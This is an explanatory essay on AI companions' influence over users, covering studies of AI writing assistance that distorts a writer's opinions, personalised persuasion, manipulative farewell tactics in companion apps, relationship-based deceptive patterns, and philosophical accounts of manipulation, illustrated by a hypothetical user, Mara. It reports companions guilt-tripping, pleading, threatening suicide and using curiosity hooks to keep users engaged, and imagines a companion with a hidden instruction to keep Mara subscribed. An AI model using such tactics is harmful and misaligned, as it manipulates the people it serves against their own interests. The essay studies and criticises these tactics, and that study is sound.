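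Writers edited the AI-written paragraph only 23% of the time, and most of the changes were small. In 63% of cases they preferred it to their own, often because they thought it reflected their opinion better. But to readers who did not know about the AI, it made the writer seem 4.5 points more extreme, 7.8 points more confident and 9.6 points more optimistic on 100-point scales. Some distortion remained even when the model was asked only to improve or rewrite the writer's own paragraph.

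Most writers said they would not want AI to make their political views seem more extreme. But in a test with 669 other writers, warnings that AI tends to do this did not reliably change how often they edited the AI paragraph or preferred it to their own. A technical remedy worked better, in which the model wrote several drafts and software chose the one whose apparent position was closest to the writer's. This cut the added extremity by more than half, but the share of writers who preferred the AI paragraph fell from 59% to 49%. A company that trains its model on users' preferences would therefore have a reason not to use this remedy.

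Röttger and colleagues then tested persuasion on 7,996 new readers, who rated their agreement with political proposals before and after reading a paragraph about each. AI-assisted paragraphs moved readers 1.41 points more on a 100-point scale than paragraphs the same writers had produced alone. The difference was 2.87 points where AI had most distorted the impression of the writer and undetectable where AI had distorted that impression least.

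AI changed readers' impressions most when the writer's own paragraph was weak, so readers may have been persuaded by a better argument rather than by the distortion itself.

These are effects on readers. A person who approves an overconfident paragraph may remain as unsure as she was before, and researchers would have to ask her again afterwards to find out whether her opinion had changed. The experiments used political paragraphs, so the results may not apply to letters to employers. If the same distortion does occur in those letters, an employer could think that an undecided candidate has made up her mind.

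### Mara's reply to the employer

Mara has not decided whether to take a job she has been offered, or whether to ask for another week. She types "Thank you so much for the offer. I've thought about it a great deal, and" and pauses. Her AI companion suggests "I don't think this is the right time for me to move." The sentence sounds gracious, so she accepts the suggestion.

She has been trying to work out whether this is the right time. Her letter now reads as if she has settled the question, and the natural next sentence explains why. She thinks of her friends and the higher rents, and writes about both. Nothing in the letter prompts her to think about how bored she is at work. When she reads it through, she finds a sensible argument for staying, mostly in her own words.

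Mara can delete the suggested phrase, but she may not see any need to. When early testers of the As-If Machine typed "I was", the system sometimes completed the sentence with an emotion they did not feel. They could tell it was wrong, and they objected. Mara has no settled view to compare the suggestion with, so a definite statement may sound as true to her as its opposite would.

The companion could have suggested "I'd be grateful for another week before I give you an answer," which would have been just as polite and left the question open. It may have suggested the refusal because of a hidden instruction to keep her subscribed, or because letters that begin like hers often end in a refusal. Whether influence that she doesn't notice counts as manipulation is a separate question.

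If Mara sends the letter that evening, the employer will read a confident refusal and may offer the job to someone else. She could lose the job without ever believing that it was the wrong time to move.

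## How personal data and attachment strengthen the influence

A system that knew nothing about Mara could have suggested the same polite refusal, but her companion can draw on a year of her conversations, and she has grown fond of it. That history and her attachment could each make its advice, songs and drafts more persuasive. Researchers have tested personalisation many times, with conflicting results. They have tested the effect of attachment much less, and mostly in conversations too short for anyone to become attached.

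### How personal data gets into the content

The most obvious personal data are facts the user has stated. Mara once told her AI companion that her friends sat up with her through a bad winter, and when she asks it for a song, it mentions that winter in a verse.

The model can also infer things a user never stated. Someone who keeps asking whether her messages sounded rude probably hates to disappoint people. The software might store this as a note, or the model might infer it again from the current conversation. Deleting a saved memory therefore doesn't necessarily remove everything the system can work out about her.

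The user's reactions also provide evidence about what moves her. If she wrote back at length about a nostalgic song and ignored a funny one, the record of those reactions can shape the next song.

All of this can improve advice, as knowing that Mara was bored at work improved the candid reply about the job offer. It can also help a companion with a hidden aim decide what to leave out.

### Why experiments on personalisation disagree

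In *The Potential of Generative AI for Personalized Persuasion at Scale* (2024), Sandra Matz and colleagues had ChatGPT write advertisements and political appeals for people with a particular personality or outlook. Across studies with 1,788 people in total, the messages were more persuasive when they matched the reader's personality or outlook.

In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Francesco Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people hold live online debates with either another person or GPT-4. Some opponents received basic facts about the participant, such as age, gender, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these facts, it was more persuasive than a human opponent 64% of the time, excluding ties. Without them, it had no clear advantage.

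Much larger experiments have found less. Personalisation added little in the political conversations that Hackenburg and colleagues ran with nearly 77,000 people.

The studies may disagree partly because they made different comparisons. For their main result, Salvi and colleagues compared a personalised GPT-4 with a human, which combines the effect of the personal facts with any advantage GPT-4 already had. Their test without the facts was inconclusive, so it leaves open whether GPT-4 had such an advantage, and the contrast between the two results is weak evidence that the facts made the difference. Hackenburg and colleagues directly compared AI conversations with and without personalisation, in far larger groups.

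The experiments also measured different things. Matz and colleagues relied largely on readers' judgements of the messages, which only weakly predict what people do afterwards.

Personal data may also matter more when the content is short. Suppose there are five reasons for staying in a city, and each person cares about only one of them. Hearing that reason moves her 10 points towards staying, and the other four have no effect. A long piece of advice can mention all five, so it moves everyone by 10 points whether or not the system knows anything about them. A short song has room for only one reason, so without personal data the system has to guess, and it guesses right one time in five.

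| | Average effect without personal data | Average effect with personal data |
|---|---|---|
| Long advice that mentions all five reasons | 10 | 10 |
| Short song that mentions one reason | 2 | 10 |

The invented example is simplified, since real people care about several things at once and a long list can bore them. But it shows how personalisation could add little to a conversation containing dozens of claims and still add a lot to a song or a picture. If so, the large political experiments are a poor guide to the influence of art made by AI companions.

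The little evidence on art doesn't settle whether personal data strengthens the influence. Personal details added little to Powdthavee and colleagues' letters or to Kim and colleagues' predictions about pictures. But a companion's notes often reveal much more about a person's current worries than a child's name or a personality score does.

### What a year of conversation adds

Salvi and colleagues gave GPT-4 facts that fit many thousands of people. Besides Mara's reasons for and against the job, her companion may have a record of what she is ashamed of and what time she tends to write when she is tired and low.

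A companion can also try a different appeal on another day if one fails, whereas a laboratory conversation ends after a few minutes. If Mara dismisses a remark about rents on Monday, the companion can write about her friends on Tuesday, with Monday's reaction in its input. In the simulations by Williams and colleagues, models learned through training to use cues of this kind.

More data does not always strengthen the influence, though. A note about a quarrel may be months out of date, or the software may select the wrong note. A song that refers to something very private may feel intrusive. Over a year Mara also learns about the companion, and she may notice that it always finds something wrong with her plans to go out. None of the experiments on personalisation used months of private conversation, so they cannot show how strong the effect of personalisation based on such data would be.

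### From memory to attachment

Memory can also influence a user by making her feel cared for. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people from seven countries who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI companion as young adults. Thirteen also shared extracts from their chats. Six had formed the relationship with a general assistant such as ChatGPT, and the rest had used purpose-built apps.

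One woman felt increasingly close to her companion as the app kept records and adapted to her, and said it became "more than a tool". Another said her companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned long before, which made her feel that he had really remembered. Retrieving a stored note takes almost no computing, but users may read it as a sign of affection because remembering a small detail takes attention between people.

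Attachment here means an emotional bond that makes a person want to keep something close and makes losing it painful. Between people, it often grows through self-disclosure. One person confides something risky, the other accepts it, and both then feel able to confide more. *Defining Relationship-Based Deceptive Patterns*, a position paper by Hiniker, Chen and colleagues for a 2026 workshop, describes how chatbots imitate these steps. The chatbot treats an ordinary remark as a brave confession and reassures the user that such confessions are always welcome. The user feels closer and confides more, which gives the system more personal data.

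A companion can strengthen the bond by expressing needs of its own. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants told his companion that he was tired of studying, it replied that it wondered whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. He had wanted sympathy but ended up asking the companion what was worrying it. Another participant said that her companion kept asking whether she really loved him, and that no amount of reassurance was enough.

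Users can feel guilty when a companion says it needs them. Hiniker and colleagues quote a user who disliked a companion's pleas not to abandon it. Many apps have a button that replaces an unwanted reply with a new one. This user sometimes pressed it but felt bad afterwards, as if the new reply had erased something the companion had said.

Fear of loss makes it harder to leave an AI companion. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) quotes a message that Character.AI showed to people who were deleting their accounts, which listed what they would lose, including "the love that we shared". In a much worse case from Chen and Hiniker's interviews, a Character.AI character threatened to kill itself when a woman told it she wanted to break up. The threat frightened her, but she ended the relationship and is now afraid to try another.

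### Relationship-based deceptive patterns

Chen and Hiniker call such behaviour a "relationship-based deceptive pattern", which they define as a design that exploits people's impulse to form and look after relationships so that users act in the product's interests instead of their own. The term extends "dark patterns", the established name for interfaces that trick or pressure people, such as shopping sites with countdown timers.

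Their participants described three groups of behaviour:

- **Manufacturing intimacy.** Companions turned friendships into romances, validated almost everything, and claimed to be real.
- **Fostering co-dependency.** They asked for care, promised always to be there, and ended nearly every reply with another question.
- **Violating boundaries.** They became jealous or insulting, started arguments, and pushed sexual content on users who had asked them to stop.

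Hiniker and colleagues also describe isolation and gaslighting. In one of their examples of isolation, a chatbot encouraged a user to cut off contact with someone and suggested wording for the message. Gaslighting means making users doubt their own thoughts and trust the chatbot's instead.

Some of these patterns have an obvious link to revenue. One participant's companion would "block" her after a quarrel, and she used up her free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more. But the interviews do not show that the company designed the quarrels to have this effect. A model trained on romantic fiction could produce jealous lovers without any such plan. A user had created the character that threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book.

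The interviews also cannot show how common the patterns are, because they covered only sixteen people, some had already posted publicly about their relationships, and participants chose which chats to share. The interviews are better evidence of what such a relationship can be like. Several people, for example, described a companion's neediness or jealousy as tiresome but kept responding to it.

### What happens when users say goodbye

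De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) measured one such moment, the user's goodbye, in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*. They first checked whether people say goodbye to chatbots at all, and found farewells in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations in three datasets. Farewells were more common in longer conversations and appeared in more than half of the longest ones. An operator can therefore often detect that an engaged user is about to leave.

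The researchers then tested six companion apps. They had GPT-4o play a user, exchange four messages with a companion and say goodbye. They did this 200 times per app and sorted the companions' replies by hand. Emotional manipulation appeared in 59% of PolyBuzz's replies, 57% of Talkie's, 31% of Replika's, 26.5% of Character.ai's and 13.5% of Chai's. It appeared in none of the replies from Flourish, a wellness app.

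The paper's abstract reports an overall result of 37% of 1,200 farewells, but that percentage excludes Flourish and is based on 374 of the other 1,000 replies. With Flourish included, the share is 31%. A more recent summary, HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), puts it at over one-third for leading apps.

The manipulative replies used six tactics. To test these tactics, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults chat for 15 minutes with Jessie, a companion that ran on GPT-4. Participants then sent a farewell and received either a neutral goodbye or one of five manipulative replies taken from the apps. They could then leave or keep chatting for up to ten minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these exchanges and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app.

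| Tactic | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Further messages sent | Further seconds spent | Intention to quit (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral goodbye | – | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Hinting that the user will miss something | 16% | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Restraint, such as grabbing the user's arm in the story | 13% | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Pressing the user to answer | 20% | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
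| Protesting that it is too soon to leave | 34% | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| Implying that leaving will hurt the companion | 21% | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |
| Ignoring the goodbye | 3% | not tested | not tested | not tested |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some replies used more than one tactic.

All five manipulative replies kept people longer than the neutral goodbye did. The most effective was a hint that the companion had one more thing to say. People sent an average of 3.60 messages after it, compared with 0.23 after the neutral goodbye. The paper's widely quoted figure of up to 14 times more engagement is the increase between these averages, and their ratio is nearly 16. Both multiples are large partly because people send almost nothing after a polite goodbye. The extra time averaged 82 seconds.

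Some of that time may reflect ordinary conversation. When someone says they have one more thing to say and then stops, people naturally ask what it is. In a sample of conversations that continued after this hint, every participant showed curiosity. The hint is still a good example of manipulation, because the companion withheld the "one more thing" just as the user wanted to leave.

### Curiosity, anger and the missing role of guilt

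To find out why people stayed, De Freitas and colleagues asked them how they had felt when they read the reply, then tested which feelings statistically accounted for the extra engagement. Curiosity accounted for the extra engagement that followed the hint. Anger accounted for some of the extra messages and words with every tactic, but not for the extra time, probably because people sent a quick, angry reply and left.

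Enjoyment did not explain any of the increase. In a follow-up with 1,160 people, those who received the hint expected to enjoy continuing about as much as those who received a neutral goodbye (both groups averaged around 57 out of 100), but they were much more curious (about 68 compared with 51). A company that measured only time spent would still see the increase as an improvement.

Politeness also kept people in the conversation. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply. In about three quarters of them, the participant repeated that they were leaving, and in 43% they replied politely. For example, one person whose arm the companion had "grabbed" offered to come back after eight that evening.

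Guilt played no detectable part, even when the companion pleaded that it existed only for the user. But Jessie was a stranger, and people seldom feel guilty about leaving someone they met fifteen minutes ago. The follow-up experiment found no difference in the hint's effect between 5-minute and 15-minute conversations, but neither is long enough to form a bond. The experiments therefore show that these tactics work without attachment, but not whether attachment makes them stronger. De Freitas and colleagues suggest that it might, particularly for tactics that rely on guilt or obligation.

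The last column of the table shows why a company might prefer subtle tactics. Pleading and restraint made people much more likely to say they would quit. The hint kept people longest and did not increase their intention to quit. Recognising manipulation seems to offer some protection. *The Prompt* reports that curiosity did less to keep people when they perceived manipulative intent. But users have little reason to suspect manipulation when a hint sounds friendly.

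The app results do not show who or what caused the manipulative replies, and De Freitas and colleagues leave the question open. An operator may have asked for them in its instructions, or training on engagement may have made them more likely. The replies came after only four exchanges with a simulated user, so they were not responses to a long relationship. Flourish responded normally to 200 goodbyes, which shows that a companion can hold a conversation without these tactics.

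### Whether users are attached or addicted

Researchers disagree about how strong these bonds are. Some evidence that they are strong comes from users' reactions when a companion changes. In 2023, Replika removed erotic roleplay, and users reacted with grief, anger and distress. *Problematic use of generative artificial intelligence chatbots* compares these reactions to withdrawal but notes that doctors could not diagnose them as withdrawal. *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief Following the Alteration or Loss*, a systematic review, includes a Norwegian study that followed 25 Replika users over time. Updates and glitches damaged their trust and led some to grieve for the companion they had known.

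According to the HBS AI Institute, Replika users in one study rated their companion as closer to them than anyone except a family member, while users of a general-purpose assistant ranked it below their human relationships. The two groups chose different products, so Replika may attract people looking for closeness as well as produce it. Ciriello, Gal and Turel (2026) concluded in *Not a Silver Bullet for Loneliness*, based on the literature and a survey of 277 active users, that age and how a person usually forms attachments also seem to matter.

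Addiction is a stronger claim, because it implies that people lose control of their use and suffer for it. Shen, Huang and colleagues looked for it in 334 Reddit posts and comments from 14 forums. They identified three patterns:

- **Escapist roleplay**, in which people retreat into stories that they act out with a chatbot.
- **Pseudosocial companionship**, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner.
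- **Epistemic rabbit holes**, in which people cannot stop asking questions.

In all three, people could get exactly what they wanted with very little effort. Many described symptoms that researchers associate with other addictions, such as conflict with the rest of their lives and relapse after trying to stop. When the team presented the work at a conference in 2026, UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reported that chatbot design might be partly to blame.

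The team found these accounts by searching for posts about addiction, so most of the writers probably already suspected they had a problem. Their accounts can show what compulsive use is like but not how common it is. The first pattern is especially relevant to created content because the story itself seems to draw people back.

*People are not becoming “AIholic”* (Ciudad-Fernández, von Hammerstein and Billieux, 2025) questions whether "ChatGPT addiction" is a useful concept. According to Shen, Huang and colleagues, the main objection is that there is too little evidence of people suffering serious consequences or being unable to function. Addiction to social chatbots also has no official diagnosis, according to *Addicted, attached, or just delegating?*, a review of research on problematic AI use.

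*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* cites a survey in which 76% of 1,000 users showed light to moderate dependence. With a share that high, the questionnaire probably counted many people who simply like the product. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that the same amount of use can be casual fun for one person and the main way of coping with distress for another.

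Most of the surveys also questioned people only once. People who score high on dependence tend to report poorer well-being, but according to *A critical narrative synthesis of psychological correlates, measurement, and reported findings*, these surveys cannot show which came first. These people may have turned to a chatbot because they were already unhappy.

On balance, the evidence that users become attached to AI companions is fairly good, but the evidence that they become addicted is weak. Attachment can affect Mara's decision without addiction if she would find it unpleasant to disappoint the companion or would rather not think about losing it.

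### What longer trials can and cannot show

A trial that randomly assigns people to use a companion can help to establish whether companion use came before changes in their human relationships. Chen and Hiniker cite a 2026 trial by Jiang and colleagues, which found that investing in a companion takes time and energy away from human relationships for some groups. This could indirectly strengthen a companion's influence, because friends are the most likely to question its advice.

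*Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, another review, describes a randomised trial that followed chatbot users for several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was associated with greater reliance and loneliness, while other kinds of use brought short-term relief. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so loneliness may have caused the heavy use rather than resulted from it.

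These trials were about loneliness and relationships. To measure how much attachment strengthens influence, researchers would have to let people use a companion for months, then have it recommend something harmless to them and to new users. They could compare how often each group followed the recommendation. Even then, long-standing users might follow it more often because the companion had given them good advice before, which is a sensible reason to trust it.

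### Socioaffective alignment

Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues (2025) propose a standard for judging relationships between people and AI in *Why Human–AI Relationships Need Socioaffective Alignment*. Alignment usually means making an AI system do what people want, but in a long relationship, what a person wants depends partly on the relationship itself. Socioaffective alignment therefore concerns how a system behaves as it and its user influence each other, and whether the relationship supports the user's basic psychological needs for competence, autonomy and connection with others.

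Kirk and colleagues also describe "social reward hacking", in which a system uses social cues such as flattery or expressions of need to gain approval or engagement in ways that harm the user's long-term well-being. Attachment is one way a companion could cause the change in ratings that Carroll and colleagues describe, since a user who has come to love her companion may sincerely rate its clingy replies highly.

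The proposal explains why asking the user what she wants isn't always enough, but it doesn't settle how to weigh her needs when they conflict, or who should do it. Mara's need for connection might favour staying near her friends at home, while her need for competence might favour taking the new job. A company that decided for her could easily mistake its own interest in her subscription for her well-being. Kirk and colleagues' paper is also conceptual and does not test whether a system trained to this standard would leave people better off.

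### What memory and attachment add to Mara's advice and song

Suppose the companion has a hidden instruction to keep Mara subscribed. Without personal data, it could only tell her that moving is hard and new cities can be lonely. She has heard this before and can easily dismiss it.

With its notes, the companion could write, "In March you told me that what you dread most is having to make new friends." That is true, and Mara has less cause to doubt the reason because she supplied it herself.

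Attachment would allow it to add: "I'd miss our evenings." This gives her no information about the job. It makes her decision partly about the companion's apparent feelings, and a user who has confided in it for a year may find that hard to ignore. The song could do the same:

> Who will I write for at ten in the evening
> when you have no evenings to spare?

A stranger would probably laugh at these lines. In De Freitas and colleagues' study, pleading did relatively little to keep participants chatting, and it made them more inclined to quit the app. Mara might also find the lines manipulative and cancel her subscription. Or she might feel guilty, like the participants in Chen and Hiniker's study who felt responsible for their companions. Nobody has measured which reaction is more common after a year.

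A cleverer companion would appeal to Mara's curiosity instead of pleading. When she says she is going to bed and will answer the employer in the morning, it could say it has just thought of another verse, about the street where she grew up, and ask whether she would like to hear it before she decides anything. She could be curious without being attached to the companion, and she would find the personal detail, taken from its notes, hard to resist. She could easily mistake the offer for kindness. If the companion has another verse for her on each of the next few evenings, the employer's deadline may pass before she replies.

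## Which influences count as manipulation when the influencer is a machine

The offer of one more verse keeps Mara from answering the employer, but whether it manipulates her depends on what manipulation is. Philosophers have proposed several accounts that are more exact than the working definition used so far, and these differ on whether what Mara's companion writes is manipulation. Philosophers devised most of these accounts with people in mind, so it is unclear how they apply when training has led a system to write a song that makes someone feel guilty and nobody planned it.

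### Six accounts of manipulation

Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum (2019) define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits the slanted autocomplete suggestions well, since few writers noticed the slant. It also explains why manipulation seems to threaten autonomy, because people can't reflect critically on an influence they haven't noticed. But guilt trips, nagging and peer pressure are hard to miss, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people commonly call them manipulation.

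Jongepier and Klenk (2022), in *Online manipulation*, add that people complain about obviously manipulative advertisements, which would make no sense if manipulation had to be hidden. Someone who thinks it must be hidden could reply that guilt trips are a mild form of coercion, or that a manipulator only has to intend the influence to stay hidden. Some philosophers require only that the manipulator's intentions be hidden. But a teenager who nags for a new phone hides nothing, and the parent knows what the nagging is for.

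Robert Noggle (1996) treats manipulation as a kind of trickery, an attempt to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of certain standards. In his view, a belief should be true, an emotion should suit the situation, and attention should go to what matters most for the choice. The usual example is Iago in Shakespeare's *Othello*, who plants a handkerchief to make Othello believe something false and feel unwarranted jealousy.

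Noggle's account has trouble with cases in which nobody seems to make a mistake. A father who gives in to nagging for a phone may judge correctly that some peace is worth a phone. In a later version (2025), Noggle argues that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, which is also a mistake. That covers a father who immediately regrets giving in, but not one who thinks he chose well.

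Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King (1986) describe a doctor who makes clear he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced she needs it but takes it to stay on good terms with him. He has not coerced her, because she could have refused, though it would have been awkward. On this account, manipulation is pressure that falls short of coercion. Iago is a counterexample, because he manipulates Othello by planting a handkerchief, which puts no pressure on him. Most philosophers who write about pressure therefore regard it as only one form of manipulation.

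Moti Gorin (2018) and Massimo Renzo (2025) define manipulation by its relation to reasons. For Gorin, it is influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, manipulators intentionally interfere with people's efforts to respond to their reasons, so that those people do the wrong thing, or the right thing for the wrong reason. Both accounts allow for honest appeals to emotion. For example, a graphic picture of what smoking does can help a smoker take seriously a danger he already knows about.

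It is hard to say which reasons matter. They could be the reasons Mara would have if she knew how life in the new city would turn out, or only those she is aware of now. A frightening story about her current employer might push her towards a move that would suit her while making her reasoning worse.

Michael Klenk's *Manipulation, injustice, and technology* (2022) describes manipulators as negligent because they choose a method of influence for its effectiveness rather than because it reveals reasons to the other person. Klenk compares this to what the philosopher Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is talk by someone who doesn't care whether it is true.

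Jongepier and Klenk discuss an example from Gorin that supports Klenk's account. A politician who doesn't care about the environment finds that voters do, gives them good arguments for protecting it, and wins. The voters have not made a mistake, and she has not pressured them, but she seems to have manipulated them. Klenk can explain this by the fact that she would have used any argument that won votes. But his account may be too broad. It seems to cover even a man who wears cologne on a date, since cologne reveals no reasons to anyone.

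Shlomo Cohen (2025) doubts that any definition can succeed. He argues that to call an influence manipulation is to see it as operating a person like a mechanism. Several features make that description more apt:

- The influencer intends to work on the person in this way.
- The influence gets into the person's head.
- It exploits psychological vulnerabilities.
- It is not transparent.
- It has effects the person does not want.
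- It departs from what people would expect in the situation.

No feature on the list is essential, and there is no sharp line between manipulation and innocent influence. Cohen's cluster view can therefore include both Iago and the nagging teenager. Jongepier and Klenk, adapting a comparison from Sophie Grace Chappell, defend this kind of vagueness by pointing out that geologists study mountains even though nobody can define exactly what a mountain is. A more serious problem is that Cohen's concept is broad enough to include calming someone's insecurities by non-rational means to make a conversation go better, which few people would call manipulation.

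### Four items from Mara's case

The accounts are easier to compare on the same facts. Suppose that someone at the company wrote a hidden instruction to discourage users from plans that would reduce their use of the app. The writer knows that some of these users would be better off going ahead. Because of the instruction, the companion produces four things:

- **Advice:** the reply that mentions the higher rent, her friends and her dread of having to make new ones, but not her boredom at work.
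- **A song:** the verse in which her friends look at her empty chair on Sunday.
- **A suggested phrase** for her letter to the employer: "I don't think this is the right time for me to move."
- **A plea:** "I'd miss our evenings. Please don't go."

The table applies each account to each item. The philosophers did not give these verdicts themselves, and a defender of an account could dispute some of them.

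| Account | Advice | Song | Suggested phrase | Plea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum) | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Trickery or induced mistake (Noggle) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it misleads her about the companion's feelings or she gives in against her better judgement |
| Pressure (Faden, Beauchamp and King) | No | Yes, but weakly | No | Yes |
| Interference with reasons (Gorin; Renzo) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the companion cannot miss her |
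| Indifference to revealing reasons (Klenk) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Cluster of features (Cohen) | To some extent | Strongly | To some extent | Strongly |

The advice is manipulation on the hidden-influence account but not on the pressure account, and the reverse is true of the plea. Mara can read every word of the advice, but she can't see that an instruction kept her boredom out of it. The advice doesn't pressure her, because she can ignore it without consequence. The plea is completely open about its purpose, and it makes leaving unpleasant. Someone whose only test is hidden intentions might still count the plea as manipulation, because the company's interest in her subscription is hidden.

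The song's influence is only partly hidden. Mara will notice that it makes her sad, and probably that it makes her feel guilty, but she may not notice that the guilt is affecting her view of the job. The song also puts some pressure on her, because leaving now feels like letting her friends down. On the accounts of Noggle, Gorin and Renzo, the main point is that she has done nothing to feel guilty about.

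The suggested phrase doesn't pressure her or contain an obvious falsehood, but it still counts as trickery or interference because it treats an open question as settled. On Cohen's view, it is less like the clear cases of manipulation than the song is, because people expect a writing tool to finish their sentences and the phrase doesn't exploit any particular vulnerability. It resembles manipulation mostly because of what she cannot see.

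Whether the companion's plea, "I'd miss you", is manipulative depends partly on whether the companion can miss anyone. When a friend says this, Mara has a real reason to stay, though perhaps not a decisive one. If the companion cannot miss anyone, the same words give her a reason that doesn't exist. Losing the evenings might still matter to Mara, and the companion could fairly say so if it also mentioned what she would gain.

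On Klenk's account, all four items count as manipulation because they came from the same instruction, which was about what would keep her as a customer. Even the fairer verse, about the creaking stair and the street she can't picture, would count if the companion had written it only because balanced songs keep customers. On Noggle's account, that verse would not be manipulation, whatever the company's motive, as long as it was not an attempt to lead her into a mistake.

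One could combine the accounts and count anything that involves trickery or pressure as manipulation. Joel Rudinow did something like this in 1978, and the result covers all four items, at least if the plea counts as pressure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this doesn't explain what makes trickery and pressure forms of the same thing. That explanation matters more to a philosopher than to someone checking a companion for both.

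### When nobody intended the influence

Now suppose the companion's hidden instructions require only warmth, and the verse about the empty chair results from training on users' reactions. Nobody at the company has read the verse or thought of using guilt to keep customers. The song and its effect on Mara are the same.

Marcia Baron (2014) gives a reason to think this can't be manipulation. She imagines someone apologising for manipulating a friend and explaining that she never realised she was doing it. The apology sounds strange, although apologising for accidentally hurting a friend would not. Manipulation therefore seems to require some kind of intention.

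In Baron's view, a manipulator need only aim to get someone to do something and be reckless about how. The manipulator doesn't have to intend to mislead anyone, and may not even be aware of having this aim. Kate Manne (2014) gives the example of Joan, who sends extravagant presents to relatives who pay her too little attention. The presents are an attempt to make them feel guilty, but Joan does not consciously intend this. Manne thinks Joan's behaviour can still be manipulative.

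Jessica Pepp and colleagues discuss both philosophers in a chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's *The Philosophy of Online Manipulation* (2022). They point out that Manne still seems to require a motive, even an unconscious one. A company could meet Baron's standard by aiming to keep its customers and not caring how its model does so. It is much less clear that the model could meet either standard, because philosophers disagree about whether machines can have motives.

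One option is to define manipulation by its effect on people, without requiring intent. Allen Wood (2014) argues that advertising manipulates people as an institution, although an institution has no state of mind. Pepp and colleagues warn against relying on effects alone. They imagine Jane, who is superstitious about cracks in the pavement. She mistakes a streak of mud for a crack and feels unjustified fear. The mud has made her emotions and beliefs worse, but it has not manipulated her.

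To solve this, they add the condition that an influence counts as manipulation only if the behaviour behind it occurs partly because it tends to have that influence. The mud fails this condition, because its power to frighten Jane doesn't explain why it looks like a crack. Facebook's advertising algorithm meets it, because it selects an advertisement partly for how likely the user is to click on it. Joan's presents also meet it, since their tendency to make neglectful relatives feel guilty helps explain why she sends them.

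Under this condition, whether Mara's song counts as manipulation depends on how the company trained the model. If it trained on renewals, and verses about abandoned friends got people to renew, the verse exists partly because of that effect. If it trained only on ratings, and listeners liked such verses for their imagery, the effect on Mara's plans is an accident, like the mud's effect on Jane. In an intermediate case, listeners gave high ratings because the guilt itself affected them. The guilt would then help to explain the verse, but its power to keep people from leaving would not. A developer could investigate by training two versions of the model, one with renewals as a training signal and one without, and comparing how often their songs make leaving look like betrayal.

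Someone could instead accept that manipulation requires intent. This ties the word to blame and keeps attention on people. Massimiliano Cappuccio and colleagues, in another chapter of Jongepier and Klenk's book, warn that holding technology responsible makes it a scapegoat, when the aim should be to understand how human agency is involved. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that young children can behave manipulatively before they are capable of complicated intentions. On this view, a company could also make sure it never counted as manipulating anyone by letting an algorithm select its messages and never looking at the selections.

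A compromise is that machines manipulate only in a looser sense. Sven Nyholm (2022) calls their effects "manipulation-like". The encyclopedia also cites Pepp and colleagues for this position, but they present it as one of three options and find a definition without intent more promising. People already say that a thermometer "tells" them the temperature, and no one is misled. Calling machines manipulative could likewise help people predict what a system will do, or criticise and regulate it, before anyone has settled whether it has a mind. The looser sense is less helpful when the literal meaning matters. If Mara's contract with the company ruled out manipulation, the company could argue that its companion had only done something similar.

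Klenk's account seems to suit machines better, because indifference does not require a plan. A process that selects songs by ratings alone ignores whether a song reveals reasons. Pepp and colleagues mention a difficulty with Baron's similar idea that manipulators show insufficient concern for the other person. A rock shows no concern for anyone, but this counts as insufficient concern only if the rock ought to show more, and it is unclear whether a machine ought to show any.

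One reply is that training, unlike a rock, is a selection process, so it makes sense to ask what the selection depends on. If the developer also rewarded accuracy and balance, the process is at least partly sensitive to reasons. Indifference is then a matter of degree. To assess it, an investigator would need to know how the developer trained the model, because the song's lyrics alone would not be enough.

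The remaining answer, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out alongside the others, is that an algorithm is manipulative if its designer took too little care to prevent manipulative behaviour. This resembles Baron's idea of recklessness, and it requires care only from people, who are capable of it. How much care is enough depends on what the designer could foresee. Experiments with simulated users have shown that training on ratings can teach a model to exploit gullible users, so a developer who trains this way without checking for such behaviour has little excuse.

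But suppose the developer checked thoroughly and the verse got through anyway. By this standard, the song is not manipulative, although Mara feels the same undeserved guilt. It can also be hard to identify the designer. One firm may train the model, another may write the instructions, and on some apps a user invents the character.

Klenk avoids some of these problems by separating the question of whether anyone manipulated Mara from the question of whether her decision was manipulated. He argues that behaviour is manipulated when an injustice explains it, whatever the source. Othello's belief that Desdemona was unfaithful would be just as flawed if Iago had been a cyborg, and it would still be manipulated if she really had been unfaithful, because the problem lies in how Othello came to hold it. So if the companion's users have a right to balanced advice, and Mara turns the job down because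 she didn't get it, her refusal is manipulated even if nobody intended anything. The drawback is that we have to know what users are entitled to before we can identify manipulation, so calling Mara's decision manipulated assumes that she was wronged and can't explain why.

### Whose standards should count

Noggle's 1996 account has another problem when applied to machines. Reasonable people often disagree about whether a situation calls for anger or mere annoyance, so Noggle judges influencers by their own standards. On this view, someone who frightens another person does not manipulate her if he sincerely believes she ought to be afraid, even if that belief is false and he is to blame for holding it.

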